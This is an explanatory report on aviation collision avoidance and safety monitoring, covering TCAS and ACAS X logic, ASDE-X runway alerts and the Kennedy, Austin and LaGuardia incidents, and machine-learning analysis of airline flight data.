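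The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. In July, the NTSB was still pressing lawmakers to reconcile the two (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Lawmakers agreed on the civilian provisions on 17 November but not on the rules for military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

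Negotiators announced a final deal on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026, before either chamber had voted on the final text. According to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026), the deal would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It would also order a national review of helicopter routes and have outside experts examine the FAA's safety management system. Routine and proficiency flights would lose the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). An evaluation flight like the Black Hawk's would therefore probably no longer qualify for the exemption.

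## Alerts already in service in the air and on the runway

Two systems in daily use already detect a danger and warn somebody within seconds. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gave the "Traffic, traffic" alert in the cockpit of the jet over the Potomac. Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X) tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground at 35 large US airports and sounds an alarm in the control tower when two of them may collide on a runway. Each system deals with a single kind of danger, and years of use have shown where each one fails.

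### How TCAS chooses a maneuver

After midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS) that works independently of air traffic control. The system came into wide use in the mid-1990s. US rules now require it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 15,000 kilograms, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). ICAO's limits are lower, at 19 seats or 5,700 kilograms.

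TCAS finds other aircraft by sending a coded signal to their transponders, which are radios that answer with a coded reply. It sends the signal every five seconds, or every second once another aircraft becomes a possible threat. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply arrives. TCAS can also estimate the direction to the other aircraft, but not very accurately.

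Dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed gives the time until their closest approach. The result is exact only when the aircraft are heading straight at each other. Two aircraft 2 nautical miles apart have 15 seconds if they are closing at 480 knots but a minute if they are closing at 120 knots, so time is a better measure of danger than distance. If the time and the predicted miss distance both fall below set thresholds, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which helps the crew find the other aircraft by eye. If the threat becomes more serious, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew how to maneuver.

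TCAS picks its instruction by projecting what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, allowing five seconds for a reaction. It chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that still achieves a minimum separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the minimum is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Limiting the climb to 500 feet per minute or stopping it altogether wouldn't achieve that separation, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS gives that instruction rather than the harsher one to descend at 2,500 feet per minute.

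Pilots have little time to react. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 25 feet a second. If the closest approach is 25 seconds away and the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft can descend about 500 feet by then, or somewhat less because it needs time to reach that rate.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, they must not both descend. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower identification number selects its maneuver first and sends the other a message, either "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend". The other may then select any maneuver consistent with that message. Choosing both maneuvers jointly would be better in theory, but this method is simpler and needs less communication.

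According to simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Pilots' procedures now give a TCAS resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction. Controllers must stop giving an aircraft instructions to keep it clear of traffic once they know its crew is responding to a resolution advisory.

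Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of midair collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in every 650 million flight hours, while the amount of flying grew eightfold. Better radar, procedures and training contributed to the decline, so it does not measure the effect of TCAS alone. The rate is about 160 times higher in US general aviation, where few aircraft carry such equipment, but those pilots also rely far more on looking out of the window, often in crowded airspace near airports.

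### Nuisance alerts

A nuisance alert is one that goes off when the encounter isn't dangerous. Engineers count these almost as carefully as near collisions, because crews who receive too many stop trusting the system.

The NTSB's Washington investigation found a national average of 21.7 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, or one in about 460. This can be compared only roughly with the collision rate, because the advisory rate comes from US airports and the collision rate from jets worldwide. If collisions would be 62 times as common without TCAS, the most favorable of the simulated results, jets without it would collide about once every 10 million flight hours. Assuming a flight lasts an hour or two, crews receive more than ten thousand resolution advisories for each collision that TCAS prevents.

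Most of those advisories are not malfunctions. Nobody can know 25 seconds ahead which close encounters will end in a collision, so a useful system has to issue advisories in many that would have ended in a miss. Still, almost all the TCAS advisories an airline pilot receives are for encounters that would have ended safely anyway. Conflict alerts in control towers have a similar problem.

Unwanted alerts are a bigger problem in busy airspace. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will continue on their current paths, and its designers tuned it to the traffic of the 1990s. Near a large airport, a pilot may deliberately pass close to another aircraft that he can see, and TCAS cannot detect that the pass is intentional. One remedy is to suppress alerts where most would be unwanted, as is done with resolution advisories close to the ground. The results of airline crews' first trials of TCAS in service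 led engineers to raise the altitude below which it withholds alerts.

A better remedy would be to reduce alerts in harmless encounters without reducing them in dangerous ones. That has proved hard with TCAS, whose logic is a large collection of if-then rules. A change to one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that engineers can't easily predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

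Traditional, slow review has helped improve collision alerts. Whenever TCAS issues a resolution advisory, it also broadcasts the details, and an FAA program collects these messages along with data on the surrounding traffic. According to Katz and colleagues, this kind of monitoring showed how TCAS alerts interact with the layout of the airspace, which let the designers of its successor greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

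### ACAS X works out its advice in advance

The FAA began supporting that successor, ACAS X, at the start of the 2010s. Its designers specified how bad each outcome would be and had a computer work out the best advice for every situation, rather than writing rules for when to alert.

They did this by describing an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which chance partly determines what happens next. Such a model needs four things:

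- *The state* describes the situation at one moment. For vertical maneuvers it consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
- *The actions* are the advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them, plus "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot need do nothing.
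- *The transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible state a moment later. The model assumes that the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random, with small changes likelier than large ones, and that the pilot responds after a delay that also varies at random.
- *The costs* are large for a collision and much smaller for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.

The computer then calculates the expected total cost of every advisory in every state:

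J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here J(s, a) is the expected cost of giving advisory a in state s, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost, such as the small penalty for alerting. The sum covers every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability P, and assumes that the system will then choose the advisory a′ with the lowest expected cost. This is a form of the Bellman equation, the standard tool for such problems. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backward in time. It is done once, on the ground, and the finished table is then loaded onto the aircraft, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes.

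A made-up example shows how the penalties produce sensible timing. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 100. Another aircraft at the same altitude is 40 seconds away. If the system stays silent for now, there is a 0.3 percent chance of a collision, which adds 30 to the expected penalty, and a 40 percent chance of having to alert later, which adds 40, for a total of 70. Alerting now adds 100 and still leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, for a total of 110, so the system stays silent. Ten seconds later the other aircraft hasn't turned away, and staying silent now carries a 3 percent chance of a collision, which adds 300 from that risk alone. Alerting adds 100, plus 50 for the remaining 0.5 percent chance of a collision, so the system alerts.

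The penalties in the system's design lead it to wait until the situation is clearer, without an explicit rule to do so. In a simplified version of the table that Katz and colleagues plot, the system delays an advisory when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it isn't yet clear which will end up higher. The same plots also show a region very close to a collision where the best action is to give no advisory, since neither climbing nor descending would help any more and an alert still carries a penalty.

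ACAS X looks up the current state about once a second in flight. Because its sensors have errors, it keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30 percent chance that it is slightly below. If descending has a penalty of 20 in the first case and 500 in the second, its average penalty is 164. If climbing has penalties of 600 and 20, its average is 426. The system would advise the pilot to descend unless another advisory had a lower average penalty. TCAS instead uses a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position.

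ACAS X meets some requirements by adding penalties during the lookup. For example, it penalizes instructions to descend when the aircraft is near the ground, and any maneuver that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft. It uses the same messages as TCAS because both systems will be in use for years. If several aircraft are close at once, ACAS X finds the worst expected result of each advisory across all of them and picks the advisory whose worst result is least bad.

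### Testing and proving the logic

A table of costs is easy to install and update, but a reviewer can't read through it like a set of rules, so the designers had to rely more on testing. They built statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, using nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, and used the models to simulate encounters. They then counted near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. By one estimate, fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

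Such events are so rare that plain random simulation can require billions of encounters, so analysts generate more of the dangerous ones and then correct the statistics. Tuning the costs took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares the two systems on several sets of simulated encounters and reports that ACAS X significantly improves both safety and alert rates. The paper's stress-testing method uses machine learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail. RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

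A simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models real traffic and pilots. The test team flew 279 scripted encounters, then had airline-type crews fly with the system across the United States for nine months. The nine months of flights showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software still needed changes after the simulations.

Mathematicians have also tried to prove that the logic is safe. Their proofs treat a flight as a loop that repeats any number of times. In each cycle, the system either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one that passes a safety test, the pilot responds, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if the aircraft start in a safe position, they never collide. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates this result and extends it to a second version of the safety test, an explicit formula that omits the time variable and is easier to use.

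The theorem depends on assumptions, such as how fast the pilot reacts. It covers only the safety test, so someone has to check separately whether every entry in the ACAS X table passes. Engineers can use the proof to identify exactly which advisories to worry about, which they can't do with simulation, but the proof offers no protection against a pilot who ignores the advisory or another aircraft whose position nobody knows.

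### Versions for aircraft with no pilot on board

Different versions of ACAS X suit different aircraft. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS on airliners, ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for small ones. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, is the version that the NTSB simulated after the Washington collision.

Many uncrewed aircraft can't climb or descend as fast as a jet, so their versions use gentler vertical maneuvers and add turns. The state for turns has seven variables instead of five: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) gives five horizontal advisories, which are clear of conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The two extra variables make the table much larger, and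 researchers have tried several ways to shrink it. Small neural networks were among the first, and checking that such a network always gives sensible advice became an early test case for neural network verification.

Turns are also harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. To avoid each other vertically, one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, say to the right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less obvious. ACAS Xu therefore uses a separate table to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

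Aircraft that can hover could slow down or stop to avoid a collision, but studies have found little benefit from speed changes in the last minute before one. Speed changes may be more useful earlier, for keeping aircraft apart. Uncrewed aircraft may also need radar or cameras to detect gliders and ultralights that have no transponder, and those sensors are harder to model than transponders.

The largest difference is who responds. An advisory to an uncrewed aircraft must either travel over a radio link to a remote pilot or go straight to the autopilot. A remote pilot has to respond over the same link, and any delay uses up some of the time TCAS allows for a pilot at the controls to react. Automatic response removes that delay and the chance that a person will disobey, as happened at Überlingen, but also the person who might recognize a false track. Once the danger has passed, an airline crew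 steers back to its route. Katz and colleagues list doing this automatically, without causing a new conflict, as work in progress.

Designers of these versions also have less traffic data. For aircraft that barely exist yet, such as air taxis, they have to base their encounter models partly on expert judgment.

### How ASDE-X watches a runway

On the ground, pilots and drivers mostly avoid one another by following the controller's instructions. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission or at the wrong time. In 1991 the NTSB recommended technology to warn of incursions, and in 2009 the FAA installed ASDE-X at New York's Kennedy airport.

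ASDE-X combines several sources of position data because each has gaps. Surface radar detects anything large enough to reflect its signal but can't identify it. In multilateration, receivers around the airport pick up the same transponder signal at slightly different times, and a computer calculates the transponder's position from the differences. ASDE-X also receives ADS-B broadcasts, as well as data on approaching flights from the system that tracks arriving traffic. It merges all of this into one labeled track for each aircraft or vehicle and shows the tracks on a map in the tower. It then predicts where each aircraft or vehicle is going, and if two are about to conflict on a runway, the display identifies them and a voice alert announces the problem.

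At 20 airports, ASDE-X also controls red lights set into the pavement where taxiways meet runways. The lights come on without any action by a controller when an airplane is landing or taking off, and warn anyone about to cross the runway.

### Kennedy and Austin, three weeks apart

On the evening of 13 January 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 with 149 people on board was taxiing at Kennedy airport for a flight to London. The crew was checking takeoff figures that had arrived late. The captain missed a right turn, took the next one and crossed runway 4L, where a Delta Boeing 737 with 159 people on board had just started its takeoff. The ground controller had seen the 777 swing left past its turn and assumed it was making a wide right turn, as large airplanes often do. The runway controller was talking to other crews. The times and distances below come from the NTSB's *Runway Incursion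 and Rejected Takeoff* (2024).

| Time | American 777 | Delta 737 | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:44:30 | Turns toward the runway | Begins takeoff | None |
| 20:44:40 | Nose reaches the hold line at 11 knots | 3,900 feet from the crossing, at 47 knots | Red lights come on |
| 20:44:42 | Moving toward the runway | Accelerating | ASDE-X announces that the runway is occupied |
| 20:44:47 | Moving toward the runway | Accelerating | Controller cancels the takeoff |
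| 20:44:50 | Nose enters the runway | 2,700 feet from the crossing, at 94 knots | None |
| 20:44:51 | On the runway | Throttles move to idle | Controller repeats the cancellation |
| 20:44:53 | Nose passes the centerline | 2,300 feet from the crossing, at its top speed of 105 knots | None |
| 20:45:02 | Clear of the runway | 1,000 feet from the 777, at 49 knots | None |
| 20:45:23 | Clear of the runway | Stops 500 feet short of the crossing | None |

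The controller took five seconds to act on the alert and the Delta crew took another four, during which the 737 nearly doubled its speed. The NTSB judged that the alert and the controller's prompt response probably prevented an accident. The recorded speeds support that judgment but don't prove it. If the 737 had kept accelerating at the same rate, it would have been about 200 feet from the crossing when the 777's tail left the runway. It might have missed the 777, but a difference of a few seconds in taxiing would have changed the margin.

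The red lights helped less because they came on just as the 777's nose reached the line where it should have stopped. They come on when a departing airplane passes 30 knots while accelerating briskly, or 50 knots in any case. Two of the six lights were probably out of order, which FAA rules allow. The crew noticed the lights, understood that something was wrong and sped up to get across, which was probably the best thing to do by then. The ground controller had similarly decided not to call the 777, in case its crew slowed down or stopped on the runway.

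The airport in Austin, Texas, had no ASDE-X on 4 February 2023. It was dark, and the fog was so dense that the controller couldn't see the runway. He cleared a Southwest Boeing 737 to take off while a FedEx Boeing 767 was on final approach to the same runway. He expected the 737 to be gone in time, but its crew stayed on the runway to run up the engines and didn't tell him they needed longer. *Runway Incursion and Overflight*, the full report on the case, gives the required separation as two miles, and the airplanes came far closer than that.

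The FedEx first officer prevented a collision. According to the NTSB (2023), he called for a go-around at an altitude of about 150 feet, when he saw the outline of the 737 through the fog. The agency first estimated that the airplanes came within 115 feet of each other, and later revised this to between 150 and 170 feet. The two airplanes carried 131 people.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on Austin gives the controller's wrong assumption as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include the FAA's failure to require surface detection equipment at the airport and alerts sent directly to flight crews. In *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision*, the NTSB said surface detection equipment could have alerted the controller to the shrinking gap between the aircraft.

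The two cases also differ in ways that could have affected the outcomes. Kennedy's controllers could see the airplanes' lights, and both crews there were on the ground. Still, the controller at Austin couldn't see the runway, which is when an electronic map is most useful. He was relying on a mental picture, and nothing in the tower showed him that it was wrong.

### The LaGuardia collision

At 23:37 on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to the hospital, according to the NTSB's summary page, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). LaGuardia's ASDE-X and red runway lights were both running.

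The truck was one of seven vehicles on their way to an emergency at a terminal. One controller was handling both the runway and the taxiways while a colleague coordinated the response. He had already cleared the jet to land when he told the vehicles they could cross. At that moment the jet was a quarter of a mile from the runway and about 130 feet above the ground.

ASDE-X gave no alert. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) explains that none of the vehicles had a transponder, so the system could detect them only by radar. The vehicles were waiting close together, and their radar echoes kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets for the seven vehicles. Because ASDE-X couldn't establish a reliable track for the truck, it couldn't predict that the truck and the jet would meet.

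In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to put transponders on their vehicles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that transponders should be standard equipment, but that investigators still had to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash. The published times give reason to doubt that it could. At Kennedy, ASDE-X sounded two seconds after the 777 reached the hold line. The LaGuardia controller first told the truck to stop at 23:37:12, before it had crossed its hold line and about 12 seconds before the collision. An alert timed like Kennedy's would have come after he had seen the problem. Transponders might have helped him earlier by showing seven labeled vehicles beside the runway, but only if he had looked at the display before he spoke.

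The controller's instruction to stop didn't work either, and the truck kept accelerating. One of its crew recalled hearing "stop stop stop" on the radio but not knowing whom it was for, and realized only after a later call that it was meant for them. A TCAS advisory avoids this confusion because it sounds in the cockpit of the aircraft that has to move.

The red lights were the only warning aimed directly at the truck. They came on at 23:36:51, while the truck was waiting 460 feet from the runway, and were still on when it set off. The crew had the controller's permission to cross and drove past the lights. The NTSB has not yet explained why they followed the controller rather than the lights. In the air, by contrast, pilots follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's orders. The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, as the truck reached the edge of the runway, because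 they are designed to switch off just before an airplane passes so that waiting traffic can move promptly.

### Runway alerting in the United States now

The FAA has stopped installing ASDE-X at more airports because it considers the system too expensive to buy and maintain. Thirty-five of the busiest US airports have ASDE-X, and a few others have a related system called Airport Surface Surveillance Capability, but more than 500 US airports hold an operating certificate. Fortune (2026) reported that, by late April 2026, emergency vehicles were getting transponders in response to the LaGuardia collision.

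The most serious runway incursions rose by 44 percent in 2025, although the total fell slightly (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*). Severe incursions are rare, so chance may explain part of the increase. They also keep happening at large airports. In June 2026 two airplanes nearly collided in Boston because a false alert from a cockpit warning light slowed one takeoff and a controller forgot which airplane he had cleared (Cooper, 2026, *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*).

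The NTSB wants runway warnings to go directly to flight crews, who can stop the airplane. In 2000 it asked the FAA to require a system that would do this at all airports with scheduled passenger service. In 2024 it closed that request, judging the FAA's handling of it unacceptable, and instead called for cockpit alerts about traffic on the runway or on approach, first on new airliner designs and then on existing airliners. Such alerts could use ADS-B, so they wouldn't depend on the airport's equipment. At Kennedy they could have saved some or all of the five seconds that the controller needed. At LaGuardia they would not have helped unless the truck had been broadcasting its position.

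### Why these systems cover so few dangers

TCAS and ACAS X work well because they address an unusually narrow problem. A collision between two aircraft depends on a few quantities that sensors can measure directly. The pilot has only a few useful responses, and each has a predictable effect within half a minute. Engineers can therefore simulate millions of encounters and quantify the benefit.

Covering more kinds of danger quickly makes this approach impossible. A table with ten possible values for each of five variables has 100,000 entries. Ten more variables, for things like weather, fatigue, fuel and controller workload, would bring it to a thousand trillion, and nobody has the data to say how those variables change from one second to the next. The IASMS that the National Academies proposed is meant to catch combinations of such conditions, so it can't simply be a larger version of ACAS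 X.

ASDE-X covers a more complicated setting, with vehicles as well as aircraft, and already shows some limitations. It leaves the choice of action to the controller, who has to read the alert, work out who should stop and tell them over a shared radio frequency. It also depends on equipment carried by the aircraft and vehicles it tracks. The Black Hawk over the Potomac wasn't broadcasting ADS-B, and the truck at LaGuardia had no transponder. In both cases the missing equipment was ordinary, and neither the helicopter nor the truck belonged to the airline whose passengers were at risk.

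## Finding warning signs in airline flight data

TCAS and ASDE-X each detect one danger that engineers defined in advance. An airline's safety analysts look more broadly for anything going wrong across thousands of flights, including problems nobody has described yet. They work mostly from recordings that the airline downloads after landing. NASA has worked with American Airlines for about a decade, and more recently with its regional subsidiary Envoy, on software to find such problems sooner, in some cases during the flight.

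Much of this research concerns unstable approaches. Embry-Riddle's *Predicting Pilot Misperception of Runway Excursion Risk Through Machine Learning Algorithms* gives the FAA's definition of a stable approach, in which the aircraft is at its target speed and correct attitude, set up for landing, descending at a normal rate and flying straight toward the touchdown zone. Crews check this at 1,000 feet and again at 500. If the approach fails the check, they must abandon it and go around (Wang, *A Methodology for Nowcasting Unstable Approaches*, 2016). Landing anyway is a common factor in accidents where an aircraft runs off the runway. Most unstable approaches end safely, so researchers have many to study.

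### Fixed limits and what they miss

The usual method compares recorded values with limits the airline set in advance. For example, if an aircraft is more than 20 knots above its target speed at 1,000 feet, the software logs an exceedance, and analysts count exceedances by runway, fleet or month. The method is easy to run, and a pilot can see at once which limit the flight exceeded.

Exceedance detection only finds problems that somebody thought to write a limit for, and most limits apply to one value at a time. A flight can stay inside every limit and still be in trouble because of how the values combine. Nobody could write limits for all the combinations. NASA's *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations* (Stephens and Oza, 2025), an account of what airlines would need for in-time monitoring, reports that an Airbus A350 produces up to 400,000 data parameters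 per flight. An exceedance also records the unwanted event itself, so it comes too late to help that flight.

Experts also have limited time. Ellis's slides for the National Academies, *In-Time Aviation Safety Management Systems* (2024), show a typical airline's review process, in which each department's data group spends about 8 to 10 hours a month on analysis and the board above it spends 2 to 4. If a new method produces a long list of suspicious flights, reviewing them will take up some of those hours.

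### Learning what normal flights look like

Unsupervised anomaly detection software builds a statistical description of a large number of past flights, without preset limits or labels marking flights as good or bad. It then scores each new flight by how far it departs from that description.

Take two values on final approach, groundspeed and rate of descent. They normally rise together, because an aircraft that covers the ground faster must also descend faster to stay on the same glidepath. Let x and y be the number of standard deviations by which each value is above its average, and let r be the correlation between them. A standard score for how unusual the pair is, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

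d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

As a made-up example, suppose r is 0.9. A flight with groundspeed and rate of descent both 1.5 standard deviations above average scores 2.4. If the data follow a bell curve, about three flights in ten would score at least that high. A flight with the same groundspeed but a rate of descent 1.5 standard deviations below average scores 45, which almost no normal flight would reach. Fixed limits at two standard deviations would pass both flights, even though the second aircraft is moving fast, descending slowly and getting steadily higher above its glidepath.

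Real detectors handle many more values and must allow for more than one kind of normal flight, since a heavy aircraft flies differently from a light one. In *Operational Anomaly Detection in Flight Data Using a Multivariate Gaussian Mixture Model*, Rai, Lee and Chattopadhyay describe normal flight with several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A flight far from all of them gets a high score.

Neural networks can also compute the score. An autoencoder compresses a flight's values into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and rebuilt values, so the network rebuilds ordinary flights well and unusual ones poorly. In 2025, Dudukcu, Taskiran and Kahraman reported a performance score of about 97 percent for an autoencoder that reads 20 sensor values. They designed it for an uncrewed aircraft but trained and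 tested it on recordings from NASA's public DASHlink collection. A forecasting model can instead predict the next few values and score the flight by how far it departs from the prediction. Researchers at MITRE, which is leading the redesign of the shared industry database ASIAS, explored this approach in *On the Exploration of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Anomaly Detection* (2024).

All these scores measure rarity, but rare flights are often safe. A crew might fly an unusual path because a controller asked for it. Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues therefore separate statistical anomalies from operational ones in *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective*, and an expert has to review the statistical anomalies to find the operational ones. Active learning reduces that work. The software picks the flights whose labels would improve it most, an expert marks them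 as significant or not, and the software learns to sort the rest. With this method, NASA needed 70 percent fewer labels than a manual review for comparable accuracy. In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Oza and Stephens describe a detector that picks out unusual points, followed by a trained classifier that discards the false alarms.

Missed dangers are harder to fix than false alarms. A dangerous practice that happens every day gets a low anomaly score because it is routine, as the close passes at Reagan National were. Expert labels can't help much, because the detector never selects those flights for review.

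### Finding the moment when the risk rises

Precursor methods start from a known event that analysts want to prevent and search backward for the condition that made it likely. If E is the event and x(t) is the information the software has about the flight at time t, the aim is to find the earliest t at which P(E | x(t)), the probability of the event given that information, exceeds an acceptable level. Oza and Stephens use excessive speed at 1,000 feet as their example. There may be a speed at the top of descent, many minutes earlier, above which the aircraft is too likely to be fast at 1,000 feet.

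Suppose 10,000 flights arrive at an airport, and 2,000 of them begin their descent above a certain speed. If 200 of those are too fast at 1,000 feet, compared with 80 of the other 8,000, the risk is 10 percent in the fast group and 1 percent in the other. A crew warned at the top of descent would have time to respond. But a precursor like this isn't necessarily a cause. If the high starting speeds came from a strong tailwind that persists all the way down, slowing earlier might help less than asking for a different runway.

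Ellis and colleagues report that one algorithm, tested on real data, found precursors to go-arounds, such as excessive approach speed or an aircraft catching up with the one ahead. It learned separately for each runway what speed was excessive. Another method, also tested on real data, predicted long or hard landings with 80 percent accuracy. That figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how common such landings were in the test, because if one landing in 100 is long or hard, a program that always predicts a normal landing is 99 percent accurate.

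Engine problems gave the longest warnings. A study called VIPR found signs of trouble about 30 flights before one engine shut down in flight, about 20 flights before a shutdown caused by vibration, and four or five flights before an engine fire. At five flights a day, mechanics would have about six days' notice of the first failure, allowing the kind of repair before departure that the National Academies had in mind. But these engines were known to have failed, so before grounding aircraft on such signs, an airline would need to know how often they also appear in engines that keep running.

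### Sorting safety reports by computer

Crews' written reports take a long time to read, but software can group those that describe similar events. One common technique weights each word in a report by the number of times it appears there, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of reports in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 reports, "aircraft" might appear in 9,000 and "tailwind" in 200. A single mention of "tailwind" then counts about 37 times as much as one of "aircraft". Reports with similar word weights go into the same group, and an analyst can start with the groups that are growing.

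Word counts fail when two pilots describe the same event differently, for example as a "float" and a "long landing". Newer language models convert a whole report into a list of numbers that depends more on its meaning, which reduces this problem. In ALPA's *Collaboratively Innovating Safety Today* (2025), a NASA team wrote that such methods could greatly cut the time airlines spend reviewing ASAP reports, which crews file voluntarily. The article doesn't give a measured saving.

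### Warning dispatchers about an unstable approach

An airline can warn a crew only if it has data while the aircraft is flying, which rules out most of the recordings described so far. NASA turned instead to System Wide Information Management (SWIM), an FAA network that distributes live traffic and other operational data. SWIM data contains much less detail about each aircraft than the onboard recorder's data, but it arrives in time to warn the crew.

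Analysts at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton used three models to search SWIM data for flights at risk of an unstable vertical approach. NASA staff had built one of the models, which is part of a prototype called aviation risk precursor identification (ARPI). ARPI estimates each flight's risk and shows it to dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Dispatchers could then warn the crew before the descent.

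The software can draw on data from more than 200 airports. According to NASA's *Mitigating Risk in Commercial Aviation Operations*, it converts the FAA's messages into a form that machine learning programs can read, runs the prediction, and draws flight paths, live positions and a colored map of risk scores. NASA applied for a patent in March 2024, now holds it, and offers it for license. But NASA's description doesn't give the software's lead time, precision (the share of alerts that are right) or recall (the share of events it catches). An airline can't judge the tool without those figures, because a warning at the top of descent calls for a quite different response than one at 1,500 feet.

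Dispatchers already have a related commercial tool, SafeFlight, which Robust Analytics developed with money from NASA's small-business program. According to NASA, it combines weather, traffic density, equipment outages, and the fatigue and workload of crews and controllers to predict risk for every 15 minutes of a four-hour period. Airlines were using it at 17 of the 20 busiest US passenger airports, and it covered 47.9 percent of scheduled passenger flights, according to NASA figures from before mid-2024. Airlines are evidently willing to accept risk forecasts in their control centers, though this doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

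### Combining many simple classifiers

A University of Florida team working with NASA has published fuller results for a different method. In *Multiclass Flight Anomaly Detection Using Sensor Fusion Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Juarez Garcia, Beres and colleagues (2024) avoided large neural networks because they wanted a detector whose reasoning pilots could follow. They used 99,837 flights from NASA's public collection, each with 20 values recorded every second for the 160 seconds before touchdown. Of these, 7.02 percent were too fast, 2.21 percent were too high, 0.96 percent had their flaps set at least 60 seconds late, and the rest counted as normal. "Too fast" and "too high" meant two standard deviations above normal flights, so the labels mark unusual approaches, not necessarily dangerous ones.

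The method puts the values on a common scale and uses only their order from lowest to highest. Four values, such as pitch, roll, drift and flap position, have 24 possible orders. The software counts how often each order occurs in each class at each second of the training flights. For a new flight, it estimates which class best fits the current order. The researchers built 20 of these classifiers, each using a different set of four values.

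The classifiers often disagree, and some are much better than others at spotting a particular problem. Dempster-Shafer theory is a way to combine them that lets each one express ignorance. A classifier divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and can assign part of it to "don't know". In this method, the "don't know" share is large when orders similar to the observed one point to different classes. For two classifiers and two possible answers, normal (N) and abnormal (A), with U for "don't know", the combined support for "abnormal" is

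m(A) = [m₁(A)m₂(A) + m₁(A)m₂(U) + m₁(U)m₂(A)] / (1 − K)

K is the conflict between them, m₁(A)m₂(N) + m₁(N)m₂(A). An example from Juarez Garcia and colleagues shows the effect:

| | Normal | Abnormal | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Combined | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

A simple vote would tie, since classifier 1 slightly favors "normal" and classifier 2 favors "abnormal". The combined result is "abnormal" because classifier 1's output is mostly uncertain.

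The researchers tested both ways of combining the classifiers on about 190 flights from each of the four classes. On average, flights reached the stability check at 1,000 feet with 93 seconds left before touchdown. The second column of the next table uses that average to show how much notice a crew would have had before the check. Each flight has one correct label, so the paper's overall F1 score is the share of flights classified correctly, which would be 25 percent for random guessing.

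| Seconds before touchdown | Seconds before 1,000 feet (average) | Correct, simple vote | Correct, Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 67 | 39% | 41% |
| 140 | 47 | 44% | 46% |
| 120 | 27 | 48% | 51% |
| 100 | 7 | 54% | 58% |

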